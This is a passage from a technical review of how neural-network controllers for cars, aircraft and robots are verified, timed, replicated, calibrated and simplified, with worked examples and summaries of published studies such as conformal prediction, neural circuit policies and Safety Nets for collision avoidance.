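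With the revised envelope, they verified a cruise network of 256 ReLUs and over 12,000 parameters. Allowing an error of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration raised the proof time from 2 to 9.3 minutes. A second tool then took an hour and a half to generate fixed-point code for the network, with rounding error that provably stays within that limit. For two of the nine VerticalCAS networks, allowing for error raised the proof time from 19 to 27 minutes and from 16 to 19 minutes. The nine networks together are unsafe, so these two proofs do not certify the complete system.

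The tolerance that the proof establishes can also reduce the computation a controller needs. A controller for the robot runs in 68 processor cycles with 32-bit numbers. Because the proof allows an error of 0.25 in the speed, 17-bit numbers are enough, which cuts the time to 30 cycles.

The guarantee still depends on the model of the plant. If the real brakes are weaker than the model and its error limit allow, the proof does not apply, however long its time horizon.

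### Why nobody can state the property for a camera

In all these proofs, the controller's inputs are measured quantities such as speed and distance. For a camera-based controller, nobody can state the property to prove, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A pedestrian may be partly hidden, in costume, far away or lying on the road, and each case can look different as the light changes. A definition that could decide for every image whether it contains a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector, and engineers could use it instead of the network.

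One workaround is to replace the camera and its network with an error model. For the cruise controller, the model might limit the difference between the measured gap and the true gap to at most 2 metres. The first reachability step then uses measured gaps from 77 to 102 instead of 79 to 100, and the rest of the analysis is unchanged. This proves that the car is safe *if* the perception error stays within 2 metres.

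The proof does not show that the condition is true. Engineers can estimate how often it fails by testing, but finite testing limits the accuracy of that estimate. The worst failures are also unlike small errors. If the network misses the car in front, the controller may respond as if the road were open, and no reasonable bound on distance error covers that.

Probabilistic models replace the fixed limit with a distribution of errors. In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They measured how often its network mistook one position for another on a set of images, and used these rates in a model of the closed loop. The calculated risk is only as accurate as these rates. A model that draws each step's error independently will underestimate the risk when glare or fog causes the same mistake for several seconds.

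If engineers know only the mean and covariance of an error, they can prepare for the worst distribution that fits them. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, applies this idea to networks and closed loops. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. For a single error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its largest possible value is

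$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the margin must be 4.4 metres to cover the average of the worst 5% of cases, and 32 metres to cover the average of the worst 0.1%. If the distribution were known to be normal, 2.1 metres would be enough for the worst 5%. Not knowing the distribution requires a much larger following distance. Individual errors can still exceed the margin, and the mean and covariance come from data that may not match conditions on the road.

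A third approach, which Sydney Katz and colleagues used for the taxiing problem in 2021, trains a network to generate the images. Their generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few random numbers, into a picture of the taxiway. Joining the generator to the controller produces one network with only a few inputs, which a verifier can analyse. A benchmark in the network competition similarly joins an image generator to a distance estimator, and α,β-CROWN decided all its instances.

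The combined proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the stated inputs, but no others. A generator trained on clear afternoons may have no input that yields a wet taxiway at dusk or a vehicle across the centre line, and the proof would still be valid without covering those scenes. To extend the guarantee to the real aircraft, engineers would have to show that the generator can closely match every image the camera could take, which again requires defining all those images.

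## Predictability for engineers, operators and road users

A closed-loop proof can exclude an outcome, such as a gap below the limit, without telling anyone what the vehicle will do instead. Engineers, pilots and pedestrians all want to know that in advance, but they mean different things by it. A controller can be predictable in at least five senses:

- the same input always produces the same output
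- every computation finishes within a known time
- a second training run would produce a network that behaves much like the first
- the system's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong
- people who use or meet the vehicle can anticipate what it will do.

A network with frozen weights is normally deterministic, but this guarantees very little about whether people can predict its behaviour. The zigzag network is deterministic, yet an input change too small for any ordinary sensor to resolve can swing its output from 0 to 1. In a vehicle, its commands would look random to everyone, including the engineer who chose the weights.

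### The same answer, on time

The program around a network can make its output nondeterministic. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Randomised smoothing draws fresh noise for every decision unless engineers fix the noise in advance. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier inputs, so the same reading can produce different outputs. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 25 successive readings of 14 flight parameters. The program clears the network's memory before each estimate, so the result depends only on those readings.

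A correct command can also arrive too late. The *worst-case execution time* is the longest time a program can take on a given processor for any input. Timing many runs shows only the longest time observed so far. Static analysis divides the program into stretches without branches, uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each, and adds the bounds along the slowest path. It needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat.

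Feedforward networks suit this analysis well, because they perform the same operations whatever the input. The processor's timing is harder to analyse, because fetching a weight takes longer when it is not in the fast cache memory, and several cores may compete for the same memory. Arithmetic can also take a variable time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a model racing car whose controller had a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The time for floating-point operations was so hard to predict that the deadline could not be guaranteed without a special library.

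ACETONE turns a trained neural network into simple C code. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended it to spread the layers over several cores according to a fixed schedule, and analysed the worst-case execution time of an image network layer by layer. The bound was 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The gain was only 8% because two layers that must run one after the other account for 83% of the total. The gain was 46% in the part of the network with parallel branches.

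These bounds are not yet enough to show that a real system will meet its deadline. The timing tool did not support the intended processor, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues analysed the code for a different one, and they accounted for competition for memory only by assuming a margin. On the real four-core chip, one layer took far longer in one of ten runs than in the other nine. A slow case that occurs once in a million runs would be much harder to find.

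In timing, therefore, predictability does compete with speed. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) explains that designers optimise fast hardware for average performance, using features that hinder timing analysis, while predictable processors are much slower than GPUs. The paper's design gives each processor a local memory and schedules every access to the shared memory before the program runs. The conflict comes from how designers build current hardware, and it matters far more for a network that processes camera images than for one with 1,821 parameters.

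### Running the network that engineers tested

Engineers test and verify a network in the software used to train it, but the vehicle runs a version translated into different code for a different processor. The translation may change the number format, the order of additions or the approximation of functions such as the exponential. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose that a translation preserves the model's meaning if the translated model still meets every requirement the trained model met.

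Checking this does not require repeating every test. Let $f$ be the correct answer, $\hat f_1$ the trained model and $\hat f_2$ the translated one. For the largest error,

$$|f-\hat f_2|\ \le\ |f-\hat f_1|+|\hat f_1-\hat f_2| .$$

If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the translation can add at most 0.45. Other requirements set other limits, and the translation must stay within the smallest. For an early version of the weight estimator, the tightest requirement was that the model explain at least 0.83 of the variation in true weights. It explained 0.841, so the translation could change its outputs by at most 0.008.

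The C code on an avionics processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007, about 11,000 times less than the allowed difference. A standard 16-bit floating-point format also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but a coarser 16-bit format and 12-bit integers both failed, with differences of about 0.02. Valot and colleagues checked the limit on 4,288 test samples, so by the $3/n$ rule the chance of exceeding it on a new sample is below about 1 in 1,400. A proof over all inputs would be stronger, and they leave it to future work.

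The later helicopter project required bit-for-bit identical output on every test sample. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met this requirement. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two, and a stricter compiler setting restored exact agreement. Valot and colleagues also replaced two activation functions with a clamp that limits values to between 0 and 1. This removes slow exponentials and stops internal values growing without limit, but it changes the function, so the model may need further training.

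### Different networks from the same recipe

Exact replication preserves one particular network. Retraining with the same data and settings would produce another, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose a radar and a camera always agree on the closing speed in the training data. A network that outputs

$$w\cdot\text{radar}+(1-w)\cdot\text{camera}$$

is then equally accurate for every $w$, and chance decides which one training finds. If fog makes the camera read zero, a network with $w=0.9$ reports 90% of the true closing speed and one with $w=0.1$ reports 10%. No test on the original kind of data can separate them.

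D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones.

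D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness, such as the one created by the shortcut of steering by green verges. In the radar and camera example, which is underspecified, the robust choice is just as accurate on the original data, but training does not favor it. Extra information, such as a few recordings made in fog, can remove that ambiguity without reducing accuracy.

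In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), success rates in dense simulated traffic varied by up to 42% across twelve training runs of the same imitation-learning driver. Starting from weights already trained on photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only to 38% in dense traffic. By contrast, *CLOVER* (2026) reports a difference of less than 0.02 points among three runs of a newer driving planner. That test used the planner's standard benchmark without deliberately changing the conditions, so the runs could still differ more under other conditions.

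The same pattern appears outside driving. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights. The runs differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on familiar recordings and by 8.57 points on a new collection, where the run that had scored best on the familiar recordings did worst. More data, and more varied data, reduced the influence of the random seed but did not eliminate it.

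The spread can be larger still for proofs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers to nearly equal accuracy and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images for each. The share of images certified had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. These results somewhat exaggerate the contrast with accuracy, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy and the figures come from the perturbation size with the widest spread. Each query also had a five-minute limit, so some of the variation may be in how easy the networks are to verify rather than in how robust they are.

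Le and Cao object to picking the seed with the best certified score. They are right when the goal is to compare training methods, since luck could outweigh the claimed improvement. But an approving authority examines one frozen network, and a sound proof about that network holds regardless of how networks trained from other seeds behave. Variation between seeds matters when a manufacturer retrains, because evidence about the old network doesn't transfer to the new one.

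*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that ordinary training runs differ by only about 0.03% in their true error on data from the original source, and that much of the difference between their test scores comes from the finite test set. Runs can vary substantially under distribution shift. Chance has less effect on a network trained on every state of a collision avoidance table, because the data specify the correct output at every grid point.

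### What the system knows about its own errors

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Of 1,000 detections made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. If only 800 are, the network is overconfident. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, and that dividing their scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, corrected much of this overconfidence. The correction doesn't change which answer scores highest.

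Calibration does not show which detections are wrong, and it may not hold in new conditions. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' networks for diagnosing eye disease had almost identical calibration on images from four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth.

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a range with a guaranteed hit rate. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers compare 99 fresh estimates with accurate measurements. They sort the 99 errors by size. For 95% coverage, the rule that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* selects the error in position

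$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95 .$$

If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the system reports each distance as the network's estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres.

If the next error comes from the same source as the 99 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by size. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. The ranges are therefore valid for any network and any error distribution, but a bad network's ranges are too wide to be useful.

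High coverage needs many calibration examples. With 99 calibration errors and a 99.9% target, the rule uses the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is infinite. That target needs at least 999 calibration errors, and a miss rate of one in a billion needs almost a billion.

The guaranteed 95% coverage is an average over both operating conditions and possible sets of calibration data. A system could cover 99% of cases by day and 59% at night and still reach 95% if nine cases in ten occur by day. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they have enough data for each. Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 examples per set, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky set might give 91%.

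Driving involves many decisions, so a guaranteed hit rate per decision gives only weak assurance. At ten estimates a second, 95% coverage allows an average of 30 misses a minute. To cover a whole journey, engineers can treat the largest error in each recorded run as one calibration value, but they then need 99 runs to get 99 values.

The counting argument fails when service data differ from calibration data. If errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres in clear weather, the 95th smallest will be about 1.9 metres. If fog doubles every error, a range of 1.9 metres covers less than half of them. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends the method as a lightweight alternative to traditional verification that assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution. The method still assumes that the distribution stays the same, which is a strong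 assumption for a vehicle.

### When the controller changes the data

A controller can itself cause distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how this happens when engineers calibrate a prediction of other road users' behaviour and then make the vehicle more cautious. The other road users react to the change, so the prediction errors measured during calibration no longer reflect how they behave.

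Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a car and a pedestrian. The car starts with a generous safety radius, perhaps 2 metres, around the pedestrian's predicted path. It drives that plan many times, and the largest deviation in each run gives a calibrated radius $q$. Before changing the plan, the method adds an allowance for how the pedestrian might react:

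$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\| .$$

Here $\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\|$ is the largest change in any of the car's commands, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how far the pedestrian moves per unit of change. If $q$ is 1.2 metres, $\beta$ is 0.5 and no command changes by more than 0.4, the new radius is 1.4 metres. The car then drives the new plan, collects new data and repeats the process.

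Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set collected, except with a small probability $\delta$, rather than only on average over calibration sets. This requires using a higher position in the sorted list of deviations. For 95% coverage with $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 runs, the radius is the 989th smallest deviation instead of the 951st. With fewer than 600 runs, there is no finite radius.

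The method's weak point is its assumption, expressed by $\beta$, that a small change in the car's motion causes only a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's. A person at the kerb may step off if the car is travelling at 29 km/h but wait if it is travelling at 30, so no moderate value of $\beta$ would be valid in that case.

Two extensions also control how guarantees pass from one controller to the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely the new policy may be to produce any given behaviour. The cap removes the need to estimate the shift, which is hard when there are many inputs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries probabilistic guarantees across an update for controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions. It notes that continually adjusting the range during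 operation generally fails to give such guarantees for control. All of these methods stay valid by being more cautious about larger policy changes, which they either forbid or offset with a larger allowance.

### What pilots, drivers and pedestrians expect

People can fail to anticipate what automation will do even when it contains no neural network. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported on 20 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software was conventional, documented and familiar to the pilots, but they often missed automatic changes of mode. They sometimes looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

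Drivers can misjudge automation even while watching the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a very reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Neither instructions about the system's limits nor reminders to keep watching prevented these crashes. After half an hour of smooth driving, these drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

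For pedestrians, how a vehicle moves may matter more than what controls it. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat so that the car appeared empty, then observed 67 people at a crossing and a traffic circle. Most interacted with the car smoothly, but they hesitated when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to walk. Because a person was driving, the findings may not apply to a learned controller that moves the car differently.

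Explanations are supposed to help people predict a system, which can be tested directly by asking people what it will do next, with and without an explanation. In 2019, Andrew Anderson and colleagues did this with 124 people and a reinforcement-learning agent playing a strategy game. Some people saw a map of the inputs that most influenced the agent, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, and some saw both. Only the combination significantly improved people's descriptions of how the agent worked. In some situations, however, the people who saw both were worse than everyone else at predicting its next action.

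In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the output of classifiers of text and tables. Few clearly did, and people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it helped. In a 2021 study of models that estimate flat prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output more accurately when the model had few inputs and they could see how it worked. However, seeing how the model worked made people less able to notice its large mistakes.

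People's sense that they understand a controller is therefore poor evidence that they can predict what it will do. The same test would suit the compact lane-keeping networks that researchers present as interpretable. Engineers could inspect a network, predict how it will steer in unseen situations, and compare their predictions with its actual steering. None of the explanation experiments above involved a moving vehicle, where an operator may have only a second or two to read an explanation.

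### Learning in flight

All five kinds of predictability become harder to establish if the weights keep changing in service, but the changes can let a controller adjust to damage that nobody anticipated. NASA tested this kind of adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme.

In the first generation, a network learned corrections to the aircraft's aerodynamic model during flight. Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2004 on tests in which the aircraft recorded those corrections without using them for control. The second generation let the network act. A conventional control law used a model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface, and the network added a correction based on the difference between the intended and the actual motion. Each weight $w_i$ changed roughly according to

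$$\dot w_i=-G\,\big(e\,\beta_i+L\,|e|\,w_i\big),$$

where $e$ is the error signal, $\beta_i$ a product of flight measurements, and $G$ the learning rate. The term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero, so that they don't grow without limit.

The researchers imitated damage by holding one of the two horizontal tail surfaces still. A pitch command then also rolled the aircraft, because only one side responded. Pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft, with and without learning. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that learning generally improved the pitch response, but that pilots experienced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Pilots also adapt to the aircraft, and two learners acting at once may be harder to predict than either alone, although the flight results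 don't show whether this caused the oscillation tendency.

Learning can create a danger that a fixed controller avoids. Consider the plant from the gain-margin example, $x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t$ with $u_t=-kx_t$. With $b=1$ and $k=0.5$, removing 95% of a deviation takes 5 steps. If damage jams a control surface and reduces $b$ to 0.2, it takes 29 steps. A learning controller could raise $k$ to 2.5 and restore the original response. But if the surface then comes free and $b$ returns to 1, each step multiplies the deviation by −1.5, and the aircraft oscillates more and more widely until the controller relearns. The fixed controller is sluggish after the damage but stable in both conditions.

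A controller that keeps learning in flight is difficult to approve because its weights depend on everything that has happened during the flight. By landing, they differ from the weights tested before take-off. In 2008 Stephen Jacklin of NASA wrote that certification lacked an agreed process, tools to analyse whether learning stays stable and converges, and measures of performance in abnormal flight. Gain and phase margins describe a controller with fixed weights, so they don't show how the learning will behave.

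Freezing the weights keeps the test results, proofs, timing analysis and replication checks valid for the software, but they can become invalid for the vehicle as its brakes wear and sensors age. Retraining the network on the ground and approving it again is slower than learning in flight, and cannot help a pilot whose tail surface has jammed.

Engineers can reduce the conflict by proving a property for a whole range of weights. Valot and colleagues limit the size of the helicopter estimator's weights and use interval bounds to check that no internal value leaves its permitted range. They store the weights in a separate data file, so a retrained model within the limits can reuse the same code, although its accuracy must be tested again. The same principle could allow learning in flight if a proof covered all the weights the system might reach and every path to them. For a controller with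 thousands of weights, that proof would be much harder than one for a frozen network.

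## Simpler controllers and external safeguards

People can usually prove properties of a small controller, analyze its timing and predict its behavior more easily than they can for a large one. Engineers can therefore train a large network and then replace it with a simpler controller, or keep the large network and limit what its commands can do to the vehicle.

### Copying a network into a simpler model

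In *distillation*, an engineer runs a trained network (the teacher) on many inputs and trains a simpler model (the student) to reproduce its outputs. The teacher can label any state the student reaches, so DAgger needs no human expert.

The student may be a decision tree, which compares one input at a time with a threshold and ends in a fixed command. Each end point covers a box of inputs, so a verifier can check the boxes one by one. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues distilled networks that played games or performed balancing tasks into trees, giving more weight to states where a wrong action does the most harm. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong. Trees are less suited to slanted boundaries. For example, the required following gap rises linearly by 42 metres between standstill and 30 m/s, and a tree needs 21 steps to stay within a metre of that line, while a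 single ReLU neuron represents it exactly.

The student may also be a formula. Symbolic regression searches for a short combination of basic operations that fits the teacher's outputs, usually by altering and recombining candidate formulas. For swinging a pendulum upright, an earlier study had found

$$u=-7.08\sin\theta-\frac{13.39\sin\theta+3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta}+0.27,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\omega$ the angular velocity.

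*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) compares this formula with a deep network, a distilled network of ten neurons and the paper's own formulas. The comparison changes only the simulator's update rule. The rule used in training moves the pendulum with the newly computed velocity, while the other rule uses the old velocity, and both approximate the same physics. A score of zero is perfect.

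| Pendulum controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, other update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Formula above | −150 | −703 |
| New formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |

The formula and the deep network look equally good in the training simulator, but Cyranka and colleagues proved that from some starting states the formula keeps the pendulum moving forever without settling upright. These orbits exist even with time steps of 0.001 seconds, which follow the real motion closely, so they are probably not artefacts of a coarse simulation. The new formulas have similar orbits even though they contain no division, so dividing by $\cos\theta$ is not the only cause. The worst run found for one of them scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, the same score as a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout.

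On a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, changing the update rule lowered the average score from 383 to 381 for the deep network, from 333 to 273 for a 25-neuron network, and from 334 to 220 for a formula. The worst cases did not follow the same order, as the small network's worst run was far worse than the formula's. The deep network was the hardest to analyse. Its interval enclosures grew so fast that the team could not bound the penalty over its long bad runs, although they had done so for the simpler controllers.

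On these tasks, simplification made proof easier but reduced robustness. However, the team tuned its own students in only one simulator, and tuning them in several might have prevented much of the loss of robustness. In 2019 Jiameng Fan and colleagues proposed optimising directly for ease of proof during distillation, by penalising both the student's Lipschitz constant and its disagreement with the teacher.

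### Fewer weights, fewer bits, limited slopes

Pruning removes weights, usually the smallest, and retrains the rest. It reduces storage and can make some proofs about the network feasible, but average accuracy is a poor measure of the damage it does. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept nearly the same overall accuracy but lost much more on a small group of unusual images. The pruned classifiers were also more sensitive to image corruptions.

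Storing weights in fewer bits shrinks a network without removing neurons or connections. Lechner found that robustness does not consistently rise or fall with the number of bits, so adding precision can make a network less robust. Verification also gets harder in theory. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that exact verification of such networks is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

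An engineer can also build a Lipschitz limit into the network. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives every layer a norm of 1, so the product bound guarantees that the whole network's constant is at most 1. However, this can restrict a ReLU network more than the limit requires. For example, the absolute-value network $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$ already has a constant of 1, but its two layers each have norm $\sqrt2$, so rescaling both to 1 halves the output to $|x|/2$.

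In 2019 Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed that sorting the neurons' values in small groups, instead of applying ReLU, avoids this loss of accuracy. To compute $|x|$, the first layer outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. Sorting puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from it and divides by $\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$ exactly. Both layers have norm 1, so ReLU caused the loss of accuracy rather than the limit on slope.

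In 2019, Guanya Shi and colleagues tested a Lipschitz-limited network in flight. The network predicted how air pushed down by a quadrotor's propellers would disturb its landing, and a conventional controller corrected for the disturbance. Their stability proof required the Lipschitz limit, which bounds the network's slope. The limit did not prevent the network from improving performance in vertical landings, where it reduced a height error of 0.13 metres to about zero.

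### Steering networks small enough to verify

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) measured driving performance and provability on the same networks. Teacher networks with about 107,000 ReLUs were trained to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator, then distilled into students with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. There were two students for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. One student in each pair was trained only in clear conditions, and the other was also trained in fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at 20 mph and could drift 0.668 metres before leaving its lane.

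For the proof, they captured a clear image and a disturbed one from the same position and blended them:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{disturbed}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le1 .$$

The verifier then has one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels. It bounds the steering change separately over 16 slices of $s$. The students pass if the average change along the road stays below the steady error that would use up the drift allowance in $T=1.85$ seconds. For a wheelbase $L$ of 3.005 metres and a speed $v$ of 8.94 m/s, this limit is

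$$\frac{2L\times0.668}{v^2T^2}=0.0147\text{ radians},$$

or 0.84 degrees. Each calculation took a few minutes on a GPU, about as long as driving the case in simulation.

| Student's training | Test condition | Highway | Arterial road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | fog | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified |
| Clear only | night | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
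| Clear only | low sun | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| All four | fog | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, not certified |
| All four | night | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, not certified |
| All four | low sun | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The verdicts match the driving in 10 of 12 cases. The agreement on the highway is partly a result of how Ghalan and colleagues chose $T$, which they based on highway laps that left the lane, but moderate changes to $T$ don't change the highway verdicts.

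Two of the matches on the arterial road are also less convincing than they look. The clear-trained student's average steering change was only 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 0.37 in low sun, yet the car left the lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to intermediate strengths, where the change exceeded the limit. But the laps took place at full strength, so intermediate strengths cannot explain them. Averaging is a more likely explanation, because left and right steering errors in different bends cancel out in the average, but an error in a single place can take the car out of its lane. A certificate of this kind does not prove that the car stays in its lane. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may also differ from a real image of light fog.

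In fog, the bounds became wider as the student networks shrank, so the smallest network was not the easiest to certify. Deeper students also had bounds in fog that were 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower students with the same number of neurons. Driving the arterial road at all required over six times as many neurons as driving the highway.

### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, describe a lane-keeping controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections. They claim that it generalises better and is more interpretable and robust than networks orders of magnitude larger. Its wiring imitates a worm's nervous system. Twelve neurons receive information about the image and pass it to six command neurons, which have feedback connections and drive one output neuron.

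Each neuron has a state $x_i$ that changes continuously. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, write its equation as

$$\dot x_i=g_i(e_i-x_i)+\sum_j g_{ji}\,\sigma(a_{ji}y_j+b_{ji})\,(e_{ji}-x_i).$$

The first term pulls the state back to a resting value $e_i$. Each input $y_j$ pulls it towards another value $e_{ji}$, with a strength that depends on the input through $\sigma$, a smooth switch between 0 and 1.

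A convolutional network reduces the camera image to 32 numbers, which are the input to the 19-neuron controller. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives 75,000 trainable parameters for the combined system. In a later 19-neuron version with 444 synapses, Farsang and colleagues count 1,833 control parameters, or four per synapse and three per neuron. At that rate, the original controller has about 1,070 parameters, or 1.4% of the total. The rest are in the layers that have to distinguish lane markings from shadows. Published size comparisons also need care, because some cover only the controller and others the whole system. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) reports that the control part is 970 times sparser than a standard recurrent network, but that the whole system is 63 times smaller than a convolutional one.

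The small control part helps engineers describe what individual neurons do. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) fits decision trees to neuron activity and finds one neuron that provides finer steering when the car is to the right of the lane centre. This method describes how the controller uses the 32 numbers, but it doesn't check whether those numbers are right.

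Farsang and colleagues tested whether the wiring or the type of neuron explained the good driving. They put the same convolutional design in front of five control networks and ran each for 125 simulated episodes per season. Four networks stayed on the road in every episode, even with moderate camera noise. The fifth, which had 64 simpler neurons all connected to each other and the most parameters (8,320), left the road in winter even without noise. A network of the same simpler neurons with the sparse wiring drove without crashing, so the special neuron model was not essential.

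In this comparison, the smaller controllers were more robust, the opposite of the pendulum result, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of robustness. The 125 crash-free runs show only that the crash rate is below about 2.4%.

### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

When the correct answers are known, engineers can store corrections for a network's mistakes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built such a system, called a Safety Net, for HCAS and VCAS in August 2026. They train a network on the collision avoidance table, run it at every grid point, and store each point where its output disagrees with the table, along with the correct advisory. In flight, the program rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is stored, the program issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's.

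The sweep over depth and width described earlier favoured three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons. ReLU activations left fewer exceptions than two smoother alternatives. Training the network to pick only the best advisory, instead of reproducing every score, typically reduced the exceptions at least tenfold. The final HCAS networks have three layers of 100 neurons and the VCAS networks have five. Each network was the best of five training runs.

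| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table, one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

According to the study's text, VCAS typically needs a far smaller share of exceptions than HCAS, but in the final systems VCAS needs the larger share. The typical figures are medians, so a few poor VCAS networks might explain the discrepancy.

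Overfitting is desirable here because the grid contains every input on which the network will run. Complexity is also no longer a risk to correctness, since even a poor network gives a correct system, though it needs a larger exception table. The trade-off is between the network's size and the number of exceptions.

The last row of the table shows that a plain array is smaller than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X, but that table covers a much larger problem and stores scores. Without scores, HCAS and VCAS need only one advisory per grid point. A more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, still more than the 17.4 MiB needed for a plain array with half a byte per point.

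Safety Nets could still save memory on the real systems, which have up to 1.2 billion grid points per subsystem, because the network's size would matter less at that scale. At HCAS's error rate, exceptions stored compactly would average about 0.05 bytes per grid point. Nobody has yet shown that a network would keep that error rate on the full problem.

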